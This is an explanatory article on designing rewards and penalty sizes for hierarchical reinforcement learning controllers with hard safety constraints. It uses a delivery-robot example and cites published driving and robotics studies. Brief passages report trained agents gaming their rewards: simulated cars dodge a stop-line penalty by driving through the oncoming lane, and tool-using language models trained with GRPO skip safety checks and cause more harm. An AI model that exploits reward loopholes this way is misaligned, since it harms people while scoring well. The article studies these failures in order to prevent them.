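# Reward design for hierarchical reinforcement learning controllers with hard constraints

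## What is a hierarchical controller, and what makes a constraint hard?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical score after each action, and over many attempts learns to behave in ways that score well. A hierarchical controller is an agent that chooses among skills, such as walking, climbing or docking with a charger, instead of commanding the motors directly. It lets the chosen skill run until it ends, then chooses again. Some of these systems work close to people, where certain events are unacceptable however well the rest of the job goes. A hard constraint is a requirement that the controller must meet no matter how much reward it could gain by breaking it. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no separate mechanism for hard constraints. It maximises a single score, so anything the designer cares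 about must be included in that score or kept outside the training.

### States, actions and return

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each discrete time step, the agent observes the state, a description of its situation that might include a robot's position, its battery charge and what its sensors detect ahead. The agent then takes an action, and one step later the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which assigns a probability to each available action in each state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and action fix the probabilities of what comes next, so earlier history adds no information. Whoever designs the state therefore has to include what matters for safety, because training cannot teach the policy to respond to something the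 state leaves out, such as a person in the next aisle.

Rewards come one at a time, and an action that pays poorly now may lead somewhere good. The agent therefore aims at the return, which is the sum of rewards over a run:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, the third reward counts for 81% of its value and the eleventh for about 35%. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never stop. A task with a natural end can use γ = 1, which makes the return a plain sum. Since chance affects most runs, training aims to maximize the expected return, the average over many runs under the same policy.

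### Sub-policies and irregular decisions

Most work on hierarchical reinforcement learning builds on a framework from *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999). The paper uses the term "option" for a sub-policy, which is a low-level policy that acts for several steps and then hands control back. A sub-policy consists of a set of states in which it may start, a policy that picks its low-level actions, and a termination condition that gives, for every state, the probability that the sub-policy ends there. In the paper's example, a robot's sub-policy for docking with its battery charger may start only where the charger is in sight, and it ends when the robot has docked or has lost sight of the charger.

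Not every system keeps all three parts. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026), which also uses the word "controller" for the policy that does the choosing, lets every sub-policy start in any state. This simplifies the mathematics but removes an easy way to specify the states where a skill should not start. Sutton and colleagues point out that a sub-policy may need a time limit, in which case its ending depends on how long it has been running as well as where the robot is. In the experiments of *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026), the best-performing design ended each sub-policy on success, while the naive design ended it after a fixed number of steps. Even the naive design often beat a system with no hierarchy, though it fell behind as the tasks got harder.

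Now take the controller's point of view. In state s it chooses sub-policy o. The sub-policy runs for k steps, collecting rewards as it goes, and ends in some state s′, where the controller chooses again. One sub-policy may take 10 steps and another 30, and the same one may take longer on a bad day, so the controller's decisions fall at what Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, call "irregular time intervals". A process of this kind, where each choice occupies a variable stretch of time, is a semi-Markov decision process. Sutton and colleagues state as a theorem that any Markov decision process with a fixed set of options gives one, provided each option runs to its end. The value of choosing o in state s is then

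Q(s, o) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′) ]

where E denotes an average over chance and V(s′) is the return the controller can expect from s′ onwards. The exponent k matters. Discounting follows elapsed steps and not the number of decisions. A designer who discounted once per decision would treat a 30-step sub-policy as though it were as quick as a 10-step one.

Working at this level can bring large gains. Sutton and colleagues planned routes through a grid of four rooms, first with single-cell moves and then with sub-policies that walk to a doorway. After two rounds of calculation, planning with the doorway sub-policies had produced accurate values for every cell, while planning with single moves had left most cells at their initial value of zero. The goal in that test was itself a doorway, which Sutton and colleagues acknowledge is a favourable case. When the goal was in the middle of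 a room, the doorway sub-policies alone could not reliably reach it. A controller can do no better than its best combination of sub-policies, in safety as well as speed. If every sub-policy that gets the job done carries some risk, the controller cannot remove that risk by choosing among them.

The other drawback is that the controller commits to each sub-policy it chooses. Ascari and colleagues describe a car accelerating towards a green light, which is safe at that moment but may leave too little distance to stop when the light turns red. In the basic scheme, a controller that has chosen such a manoeuvre cannot change it until it ends. Sutton and colleagues show how to relax this by comparing, at every step, the value of continuing with the value of choosing again, and interrupting the sub-policy when choosing again is worth more.

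Actor-critic methods are a common way to train a controller. The actor is the policy. The critic is a learned estimate V(s) of the return still to come from state s. When a sub-policy ends, the learner computes

δ = R + γᵏV(s′) − V(s)

where R is the discounted reward collected along the way. Suppose the critic values the current state at 6, and the chosen sub-policy earns 1 and ends in a state that the critic values at 7. Without discounting, δ is 2, so the choice turned out better than the critic predicted. The actor becomes more likely to make that choice again in that state, and the critic raises its estimate for the state. A negative δ has the opposite effect on both. Each half depends on the other: the critic has to track a policy that keeps changing, and the actor learns from estimates that are mostly wrong at the start. In exchange, the actor need not wait for the end of the run before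 it learns anything, and δ usually varies less from run to run than the full return does.

### Where such controllers work

An obvious use of hierarchical controllers is in robots that combine several kinds of movement. In *HuMBLE* (2026), a high-level policy performs box parkour by sequencing three sub-policies, for walking, climbing onto a box and climbing down, and steering them towards a target on the floor or on top of a box. In *BAT* (2026), a humanoid's high-level policy switches between two frozen low-level policies. Its reward is a weighted sum of a score for following the intended motion and several penalties, including one for switching too often.

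In navigation, the high level usually picks an intermediate destination and the low level drives there. *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (2026), a survey, describes one method that penalises the high-level policy whenever the low level fails to arrive because it collided or ran out of time. This is a sensible way to teach the high level which destinations are realistic, but it gives the high level the same kind of signal for a crash as for a late arrival.

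Driving controllers divide the work in a similar way. *Senna-2* (2026) uses a vision-language model to make the high-level decision and a low-level planner to work out the path. Training first improves the planner using rewards for safety and efficiency, then aligns the high-level decisions with the improved paths. *Hierarchical Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the high level nine manoeuvres on a three-lane road: keep lane, move left or move right, each at constant speed, accelerating or braking. The division of labour is the same, but the high level plans with a model of the traffic instead of learning by trial and error.

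### A delivery robot

The later arithmetic uses the example of a robot that delivers one parcel per run through a building with aisles where people sometimes walk. The specification, a precise statement of what the system must do or never do, forbids the robot from entering an aisle with a person in it, and doing so is a violation. At the start of each run, the controller chooses one of three sub-policies. SHORT takes the direct route, DETOUR takes a longer one, and WAIT leaves the parcel undelivered. A delivery adds 10 to the reward, and each step of travel subtracts 0.1.

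| Sub-policy | Steps | Return before any penalty | Chance of a violation, first version | Chance of a violation, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHORT | 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 5% | 5% |
| DETOUR | 30 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0% | 1% |
| WAIT | none | 0 | 0% | 0% |

A controller that learns from these rewards alone will settle on SHORT, and over 1,000 deliveries it will enter an occupied aisle about 50 times.

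The example uses no discounting because discounting would change the gap between SHORT and DETOUR for reasons unrelated to people in aisles. With γ = 0.99 per step, SHORT would be worth about 8.2 and DETOUR about 4.9. The gap would grow from 2 to about 3.3, and every later penalty calculation would have to account for the difference.

A violation also does not end the run. A robot that enters an occupied aisle still delivers its parcel and collects its 10, so SHORT returns 9 on its bad runs as well as its good ones. By contrast, *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) treats breaking a hard constraint, such as the aircraft's load limit, as physical failure and ends the episode at once. The agent then loses any reward it would have earned afterwards, which deters violations. This deterrent would be weak for the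 delivery robot, because losing the 10 on one run in twenty would lower SHORT's average return to about 8.5, still well above 7.

### Four kinds of requirement

An engineer can turn the rule "The robot must not enter an occupied aisle" into several different requirements. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven mathematical forms of constraint, but four kinds are enough for a controller. Let N be the number of violations in a run.

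The strictest kind is a ban, which requires N to be zero with probability 1. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists cases where engineers want no violations at any moment, including collisions in driving, voltage limits in power grids and radiation doses to organs near a tumour. Many algorithms enforce a ban from outside the learned policy, for instance with a shield, which blocks unsafe choices before the system carries them out. In the first version of the delivery example, a ban rules out SHORT and leaves DETOUR as the best choice. In the second version it also rules out DETOUR, and the only controller that complies never delivers anything. Bans can have this effect when outcomes are uncertain, so *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends strict safety where a single violation would be catastrophic,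 but warns that it requires accurate models and some tolerance for caution.

A looser constraint limits the probability that a run contains any violation to at most δ, or P(N ≥ 1) ≤ δ. With δ at 2%, DETOUR meets this limit in both versions and SHORT meets it in neither.

The next kind of constraint limits an average. The designer defines a cost, which counts violations separately from the reward, and requires the expected cost per run, E[N], to be at most a cost limit d. A Markov decision process with such costs and limits is called a constrained Markov decision process. According to Wachi and colleagues, the average-cost form is among the most popular in the field, partly because a cost total has the same mathematical structure as a return.

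For the delivery robot a probability limit and a cost limit come to the same thing, because a run contains at most one violation. In longer runs they separate. Imagine two robots that each make 1,000 runs. One violates once in each of 100 runs. The other violates ten times in each of 10 runs. Both average 0.1 violations per run, yet the chance that a given run contains a violation is 10% for one robot and 1% for the other. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the general point that a suitable cost can guarantee a probability limit but that the two are not equivalent. The guarantee runs in one direction because every run with a violation adds at least 1 to the count, which gives

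P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N]

A cost limit of 0.01 therefore keeps the chance of a violation at or below 1%. This limit is often stricter than necessary. For example, the robot with 10 bad runs meets a 1% probability limit but exceeds a cost limit of 0.01 tenfold. The argument also requires counting violations without discounting. Many formulations discount costs as they discount rewards. At a discount factor of 0.99, a violation 100 steps into the run counts for only about 0.37, so a policy could meet the limit by delaying violations.

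Engineers often accept the substitution anyway, because probability limits are hard to optimise directly. Mestres and colleagues do train on them directly, and their policies worked on a humanoid robot and a small drone without further training on the hardware. They acknowledge that some assumptions behind their mathematical guarantees did not hold in those experiments.

The right form of constraint depends on the harm. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) illustrates limits on accumulated cost with an electric car that must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charger. A limit on average consumption would suit this case poorly, because a car whose consumption equals its battery capacity on average will run flat on many trips. Limits on averages suit harms such as gearbox wear, which adds up across runs, so that low wear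 on one run offsets high wear on another.

For training, a ban, a probability limit and a cost limit all count as hard constraints, because the controller may not break any of them to make extra deliveries. Many authors use "hard" more narrowly. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), for example, contrasts hard constraints with limits on expected cost, which replace a strict guarantee at every moment with one about long-run probabilities or averages.

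A preference, unlike a hard constraint, can be traded against other rewards. For example, the 0.1 penalty per step makes a slow delivery worse than a fast one, but a large enough reward elsewhere justifies any amount of slowness. The review of Lyapunov and barrier methods describes soft constraints as appropriate when they express a wish instead of a physical limit, or when the system can recover from a violation, such as a slight excess of speed. Real projects often use both kinds. The robot in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) broke none of its hard constraints in 5,000 test episodes, which suggests a violation rate below about 0.06% per episode under the test conditions but doesn't show that the rate is zero. The same robot spent 11.58% of its time outside its soft limit on base velocity. Soft constraints are still needed in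 training, since removing all of them raised the share of time the leg joints spent outside their preferred range from 6.45% to 38.60%.

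## How can small rewards hide a violation?

A designer who wants the delivery robot to keep out of occupied aisles might start by subtracting a penalty P each time it enters one. In the first version of the example, SHORT commits a violation on 5% of its runs and DETOUR never does, so the average returns become:

- SHORT: 9 − 0.05P
- DETOUR: 7

The two are equal at P = 40. Below that, SHORT scores higher, and a controller that maximises expected return learns to choose it. A penalty of 20 is twice what the robot earns for a delivery, but it only lowers SHORT's average from 9 to 8. The trained controller still takes SHORT every time and enters an occupied aisle about 50 times in 1,000 deliveries. This is an example of masking, in which other rewards outweigh the penalty, so a behaviour that breaks the constraint gets the best score.

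Once training has found the best-scoring choice, the controller behaves the same under any penalty below the threshold, whether P = 0 or P = 39. A designer who tries penalties of 10, then 20, then 30 will see no change in the violation rate and may wrongly conclude that penalties don't work on this robot.

Now suppose the designer settles on P = 50, which does work, because SHORT then averages 6.5. Later a colleague adds a bonus of 2 for fast deliveries, which only SHORT is quick enough to earn. SHORT's average rises to 11 − 0.05P and the threshold moves to 80. At P = 50, SHORT now scores 8.5 against DETOUR's 7, and the violations return although nobody has touched the penalty. In general,

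threshold = (extra return from the riskier choice) ÷ (extra violations per run)

Dividing by 0.05 is the same as multiplying by 20, so each additional point of reward for SHORT raises the necessary penalty by 20.

### How masking arises

The rarer a violation is, the less its penalty lowers the average return. At a violation rate of 5%, a penalty of 20 lowers the average return by 1. At 0.1%, it would lower it by only 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 penalty for a single step of travel. The controller would then score better by risking a violation to save one step.

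Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, found this pattern in language models trained to carry out ordinary requests with software tools. In a small share of episodes, a hidden hazard made the direct approach harmful. Checking first would usually have prevented the harm, but each check slightly reduced the reward. The standard training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), runs the same task several times and scores each run against the others. It raised both task completion and harm for all three models on both main benchmarks. On one benchmark, Qwen3-8B's completion rate in safe episodes rose from 64.8% to 85.9%, while its harm rate in hazardous episodes rose from 31.2% to 86.3%.

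Larger penalties barely helped. On the other benchmark, Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO caused harm in 99.7% of hazardous episodes. Multiplying the penalties by four reduced this to 98.6%, and by eight to 94.3%. Dong and colleagues trace the failure to GRPO's rescaling of the rewards within each group to a standard spread. In a group of eight runs where seven earn the same return and one commits a violation, the bad run scores about −2.65 after rescaling, whether the penalty was 100 or 1,000. In groups without a violation, the penalty has no effect. The threshold of 40 therefore applies only if the learner uses raw returns, and a designer should check whether the training code rescales them. *TAP* addresses the problem by giving the worst runs in each group much more weight. This brought harm below the untrained level in every case, though Qwen3-8B still caused harm in 66.5% of the hazardous episodes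 on the second benchmark.

Small bonuses also add up over a run. The speed bonus of 2 could appear in the code as 0.2 for each of SHORT's ten steps. Each 0.2 is 250 times smaller than a penalty of 50, but together they undo the penalty just as a single bonus of 2 would. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines the reward that Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka used in 2019 to train a car to drive through a roundabout. At the speed with the highest reward, the car receives a net 4.9 every tenth of a second. A crash subtracts 10, plus 1 for leaving the lane, so less than a quarter of a second of driving at that speed offsets it.

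Designers usually add such bonuses for good reasons. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a collision penalty alone made the car too conservative, so the designers added a reward for speed. They added another for keeping to the right-hand lane, because the car would otherwise keep switching between two safe lanes. The total reward is the sum of all three, so each addition can change how large the collision penalty needs to be. Even a reward meant to improve compliance can increase risky behavior. *The Missing Half* (2026) tracked the share of risky outputs while models trained on a reward for code. The share fell quickly and stayed low with that reward alone, but rose as training went on with a second reward for following instructions and system-level constraints.

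Hierarchy makes these effects harder to see because the controller receives only the total reward from each sub-policy run. If the penalty were 2, a SHORT run with a violation would return 7, the same as a clean DETOUR run, so nobody could tell from the return whether the robot entered an occupied aisle. Adding up the rewards doesn't cause masking by itself, because it doesn't change which choice has the higher average. Knox and colleagues describe a hierarchical driving controller, published by Wang and colleagues in 2020, that earns a small bonus for distance from other vehicles at every step of the low-level planner. On an empty road the bonus comes to about 7.5 for each high-level decision, which lasts about a second, so seven decisions outweigh the penalty of 50 for a collision. One way to keep violations visible is to count them separately. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical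 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a high-level cost critic, a learned estimate of future violations, on the cost that builds up while the low level pursues each subgoal.

Engineers often judge training by a plot of average return, and masking makes that plot look good. As the delivery controller shifts from DETOUR to SHORT at P = 20, its average return rises from 7 to 8 while its violation rate rises from zero to 5%. Fast learning can be misleading even among methods designed to respect a cost limit. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the method with the highest average learning efficiency also had the most cumulative violation on seven of eight tasks. On one task, its average overshoot during training was larger than the cost limit itself. Only a small gap remained at the end of training, so a table of final results would have left out most of the violation.

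Multiplying rewards instead of adding them can mask a violation in a less obvious way. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, a factor shrinks the robot's entire reward during training when the robot breaks a constraint. This deters violations as long as the reward is positive. But if the reward also contains a penalty of 1 for jerky movement, for example, a factor of one half cuts that penalty to 0.5, so jerky movement is penalised less while the robot is breaking a constraint. The designers fixed this by rewriting every penalty as a bounded positive reward for the opposite behaviour.

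### The crash rates that published rewards allow

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in detail, writing to the researchers for information that the publications left out. They propose eight checks. Four identify definite flaws:

- The reward includes hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that the hints leave the best policy unchanged.
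- The reward ranks two runs in the opposite order to the one people agree on.
- The reward tolerates more risk than people would.
- The reward contains a loophole that the agent can learn to exploit.

The other four are warnings: an outcome missing from the reward, an outcome counted twice, weights tuned by trial and error, and an incomplete published description of the problem.

The ranking check compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. The two returns could be calculated for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return. In the reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, a crash halfway along a one-kilometre route earns about 501 and staying parked earns 0. One of the seven was designed for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

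The two rewards that passed went on to a finer test, which asks how often a car could crash before its average return fell to that of a parked car. One of them, from Isele and colleagues (2018), is for crossing intersections. It gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each time step. By the estimates of Knox and colleagues, a successful crossing returns 0.8, a crash halfway returns −10.1, and waiting until time runs out returns −1. If p is the probability of success, driving and waiting are equally good when

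−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

which gives p ≈ 0.835, or about five successful crossings for every crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long and the crash happens halfway, so the reward is indifferent between waiting and driving at one collision per 0.11 km. Any policy that crashes less often than that scores better than not driving.

The stricter of the two rewards, from Cai and colleagues (2019), has an indifference point of 1.02 km per collision. Knox and colleagues estimate that a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still score as acceptable under this reward. The human crash rate is a rough estimate that multiplies the rate for drivers that age by 37 to account for alcohol, and the calculations assume route lengths and speeds that some publications didn't report. Even with large errors in these estimates, the gap would still be wide. These figures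 describe the crash rates that each reward makes acceptable, and a trained car may crash much less often.

Some designers deliberately keep collision penalties low because an unskilled agent that faces a large penalty may learn that it is safest never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest either starting from a better policy or raising the collision weight from a small value to its true one as the agent's driving improves.

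The same test gives similar results on newer rewards. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives an agent 1 for reaching its goal and −0.75 for a collision, and lets it carry on after crashing. An agent that crashes once on every trip and then arrives earns 0.25, more than a parked agent. These agents drive only in simulation, so their crashes hurt nobody. The reward in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for success and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. By those two numbers alone, driving scores better than staying parked as long as the chance of hitting someone is below 62.5%. A car trained on this reward would need some other safeguard.

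### Designing rewards by trial and error

Designers usually choose such numbers by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, adjust the weights and train again. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way, as had 92% of the 24 experts surveyed in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023).

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, design a reward for a simple task. An agent on a small grid had to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and the food and water were in different corners. Participants chose just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, but 53% submitted a reward whose best-scoring policy failed at the task in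 at least one layout of the grid. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, as a halfway stage towards eating. Under that reward, the best-scoring policy was to stay at the water and drink until time ran out.

The participants' comments suggest why this happened. While choosing their numbers, 83% compared how good each state was by itself, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over a run. A designer who compares states this way will see 0.2 per step as trivial beside a penalty of 50.

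Trial and error also fits a reward to the learner the designer used. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them did the task. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07. One reward led to a score of about 232,000 with one algorithm and 107 with another. The study used a single grid task with no hard constraint, so it is not direct evidence about penalties. But if whole rewards transfer this badly, an engineer who changes the algorithm or the discount factor should measure the violation rate again before relying on an old penalty.

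### When careful tuning is enough

There is good evidence that these weights are simply badly chosen and that better ones exist. Gigaflow, which trains simulated cars by having them drive among copies of themselves, uses weighted penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) cite a Gigaflow result of more than 3 million simulated kilometres between such incidents. They built a similar system and gave each car its own penalty weights, drawn at random between 0 and 1. Cars with a very low weight for leaving the road hit its edge more often, but raising the weight above 0.25 made no further difference. They attribute this to a car gaining very little by hitting the edge of the road. In the threshold formula, the extra return is then close to zero, so a small penalty is enough.

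Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025) report a similar success in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, although they argue for automatic adjustment. They trained a simulated 60 kg four-legged robot to walk without tilting more than 0.2 radians. With a well-chosen fixed penalty, the robot exceeded the limit three times in 25,000 steps. The penalty grew with the angle of tilt, so the robot received a warning at every step, long before it reached the limit. The delivery robot gets no such warning, because its penalty is zero until it enters an occupied aisle. Finding the walking robot's penalty also required a search over many settings, and other fixed weightings in the same comparison did not keep the robot within its limits.

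Tuning is therefore a reasonable approach when breaking the constraint gains the agent little, or when the penalty rises gradually as danger approaches. The other rewards must also have a known maximum. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) shows that, for a single decision, a large enough fixed penalty ensures a permitted choice when the options' values are bounded, but no fixed penalty can ensure it when those values vary independently without bound. The total reward available also grows when someone adds a new reward, such as the robot's speed bonus, so an engineer has to recalculate the penalty after every change.

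Raising a penalty's weight doesn't help if the penalty never applies. In the existing simulator that Sisask and colleagues modified to train their cars, a car is penalized for crossing a stop line on red, but the line covers only the lane entering the intersection. Some cars learned to go around it through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected, all of which came from a car with every penalty weight at its maximum.

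### A preference test before training

A designer can check for masking before training, using only a list of the rewards and a rough idea of how each sub-policy behaves. The method extends the comparisons in Knox and colleagues. The designer first writes down pairs of behaviours that everyone involved would rank the same way, such as "always taking DETOUR is better than always taking SHORT". The designer then calculates the average return of each behaviour, including every bonus, and checks that the returns give the same ranking. The calculation should use the learner's discount factor, since discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives late.

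Behaviours need to be compared over many runs, not just single runs. With P = 20, a SHORT run with a violation returns −11 and a DETOUR run returns 7, so comparing those two runs reveals nothing wrong. The fault appears only in the averages, which are 8 for SHORT and 7 for DETOUR. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric based on such comparisons, which measures how well a person's preferences between distributions of runs match those the reward implies. The paper warns that the result may mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person really believes.

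The last step is to find the violation rate at which SHORT and DETOUR tie. This rate is the difference in their returns before any penalty, divided by P.

| Reward | SHORT, run with a violation | SHORT, average | DETOUR, average | Violation rate at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = 20 | −11 | 8 | 7 | 10% |
| P = 50 | −41 | 6.5 | 7 | 4% |
| P = 50 with speed bonus of 2 | −39 | 8.5 | 7 | 8% |

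The designer can calculate the tie rate without knowing how often SHORT commits a violation, and can compare it directly with the specification. If the specification allows a violation on at most 2% of runs, all three rewards fail. P = 50 without the bonus leads to the right choice only because SHORT's violation rate is 5%. If better sensors cut that rate to 3%, SHORT would average 7.5 and a retrained controller would switch to it, raising violations from none to about 30 in every 1,000 deliveries.

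## How large must a penalty be?

The threshold of 40 for the delivery robot came from how often SHORT breaks the rule and how much return DETOUR loses by keeping it, which a designer rarely knows before training. Three groups of researchers have instead worked out penalties from worst-case values, such as the most reward an agent could collect on its way to a failure. All three find that a large enough finite penalty makes the best-scoring policy as safe as the environment allows. In the second version of the delivery example, where DETOUR also carries some risk, that policy is to leave every parcel undelivered, so a penalty can be too large as well as too small.

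### A bound from the reward range and the time to failure

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls a state irrecoverable if it is not itself a violation but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. For example, a car heading towards a pedestrian may be too close to stop, even though it hasn't hit anyone yet. An action is unsafe if it leads to a violation or an irrecoverable state. The designer only has to list the violations, because the system's dynamics determine which states are irrecoverable.

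The result assumes that the environment is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same effect, and that a violation follows within H steps of any unsafe action. For the car, H is roughly the time it needs to brake to a halt. Each reward lies between r_min and r_max until a violation, after which the agent stays where it is and receives −C at every step forever.

To find C, compare the best possible outcome of an unsafe action with the worst possible outcome of a safe one. At best, the agent that acts unsafely collects r_max for H steps and then pays C on every later step. A constant reward r that continues forever has a discounted sum of r/(1 − γ), and if it starts H steps later it is worth γᴴ times as much. The unsafe action therefore returns at most

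[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ)

A safe action leads to a state from which the agent can avoid violations forever. At worst it earns r_min at every step, which gives

r_min / (1 − γ)

The penalty is large enough if the first amount is below the second. Both have the same denominator, so the condition is

r_max − γᴴr_max − Cγᴴ < r_min

and solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99. If failure follows within 10 steps, γᴴ is about 0.904 and C must exceed 0.106. A designer who ends the episode at the violation can apply a single penalty instead. A penalty of C at every step forever has a discounted total of C/(1 − γ), or 100C here, so the single penalty must exceed 10.6.

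| Steps from unsafe action to violation (H) | Penalty per step, paid forever | Single penalty at the violation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 30 | 0.35 | 35.2 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 200 | 6.5 | 646 |
| 500 | 151 | about 15,000 |

Without discounting, a single penalty just above H would be enough, because the agent can collect a reward of at most 1 per step before it fails. Discounting raises the required penalty by only 0.6 at H = 10 but more than triples it at H = 200, because a penalty 200 steps away counts for only 13% of its value when the agent makes the decision.

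The required penalty also depends on whether the rewards are positive or negative. If they lie between −1 and 0, the spread is still 1, but at H = 10 the single penalty rises from 10.6 to 110.6. An agent that receives a negative reward at every step can gain by crashing early, since the crash stops those rewards. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) reports that in an early version of the study, a planning method optimistic about untried actions headed for the crash state, which carried no future negative rewards. Adding a penalty for the crash fixed the problem. The delivery robot also receives a negative reward at each step, but its run continues after a violation, so it has no such reason to enter an occupied aisle.

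The bound guarantees that the best-scoring policy is safe, but not that training will find it. Thomas and colleagues built an algorithm that learns a model of the environment, trains a policy in simulated runs of 10 steps, and recalculates C from the smallest and largest rewards seen so far. On four simulated robots, it achieved returns similar to or better than those of safe methods that don't learn a model, with far fewer violations. When the researchers set C by hand, larger values led to fewer violations but slower learning.

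These experiments don't directly test the guarantee. For a learned model, the proof requires the agent to plan for the worst outcome possible under the model. The working algorithm averages over the model's predictions instead, because planning for the worst made it explore too little. Runs of 10 steps also can't reveal a failure that comes later, and the model's errors accumulate over longer runs.

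The bound, like the threshold of 40, holds only for a learner that uses raw returns. In the rescaled training that Dong and colleagues studied, the models didn't check for hazards more often, even where a larger penalty reduced the harm they caused.

### Why long-running sub-policies need larger penalties

For an agent that chooses a new action at every step, H depends on how quickly it can get out of danger. If a controller has to wait for its sub-policy to end before it can respond, its H also includes that wait.

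A sub-policy might drive a robot through a building for 200 steps and enter an occupied aisle at the end. An agent in direct control of the motors could brake at step 190, so its H is 10 and a penalty of 10.6 is enough. The controller made its only decision at the start, so its H is 200 and the penalty has to be 646. Committing to a sub-policy also makes more states irrecoverable. For example, a car committed to accelerating towards a green light can't brake even while it still has room to stop.

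The most direct remedy is to let the controller interrupt its sub-policies. If it can choose again every 10 steps and the robot needs another 10 to stop, H falls to 20 and the required penalty to about 22. The designer can also apply the penalty at an earlier event, such as entering the aisle instead of hitting someone in it, or use a discount factor closer to 1. With rewards between 0 and 1 and H = 200, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the required penalty from 646 to about 222.

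Discounting at γ = 0.99 would also raise the threshold for the delivery robot, because it widens the gap between SHORT and DETOUR to about 3.3. If SHORT's violations happen on its tenth step, discounting reduces the penalty's weight by about 9%. Together these effects would raise the threshold in the first version from 40 to about 72.

### The viability kernel

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general result about the viability kernel, which is the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. For example, a drone that is falling too fast to pull up is outside the kernel even before it hits anything.

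The theorem also assumes deterministic dynamics and an upper limit T on the time between leaving the kernel and failing. Under these conditions there is a finite threshold p\*. For every penalty above p\*, any best-scoring controller that starts inside the kernel stays inside, and it scores as high as any safe controller can. Raising the penalty further does not change this score, because the penalty applies only when a controller fails.

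For a system that moves in discrete steps, the threshold is

p\* = [R_out(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay)/γ − V_min] / γᵀ

R_out is the highest reward available outside the kernel. R_leave is the highest reward for an action that doesn't lead into the kernel, and R_stay is the lowest reward for one that does. V_min is the lowest return that the best safe controller gets from any state in the kernel. The penalty is applied once, at failure. A smaller penalty may be enough, because the formula gives an upper bound on the penalty needed.

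If a designer knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula gives almost the same answer as the one from Thomas and colleagues. It requires a penalty of 11.6 instead of 10.6 for a violation 10 steps after the unsafe action, and 647 instead of 646 for a violation 200 steps after it. The formula is more useful when the designer knows something about the rewards inside and outside the kernel.

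Massiani and colleagues show how much this can matter using a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with a discount factor of 0.6. Their first reward was 1 at the target orbit and 0 everywhere else. The satellite can't stay at the target orbit after leaving the kernel, so it had no reward to gain by failing, and any penalty above zero was enough. Their second reward was 1 near the right altitude at any speed. The satellite could now earn reward while passing through that altitude too fast to avoid failure, and the required penalty rose to 111. Their third reward was reduced for high speed and thruster use. This lowered the reward in some safe states, and the penalty had to be at least 136. If a reward function gives reward in states where failure is already unavoidable, changing it can therefore do more than raising the penalty.

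#### How delay raises the threshold

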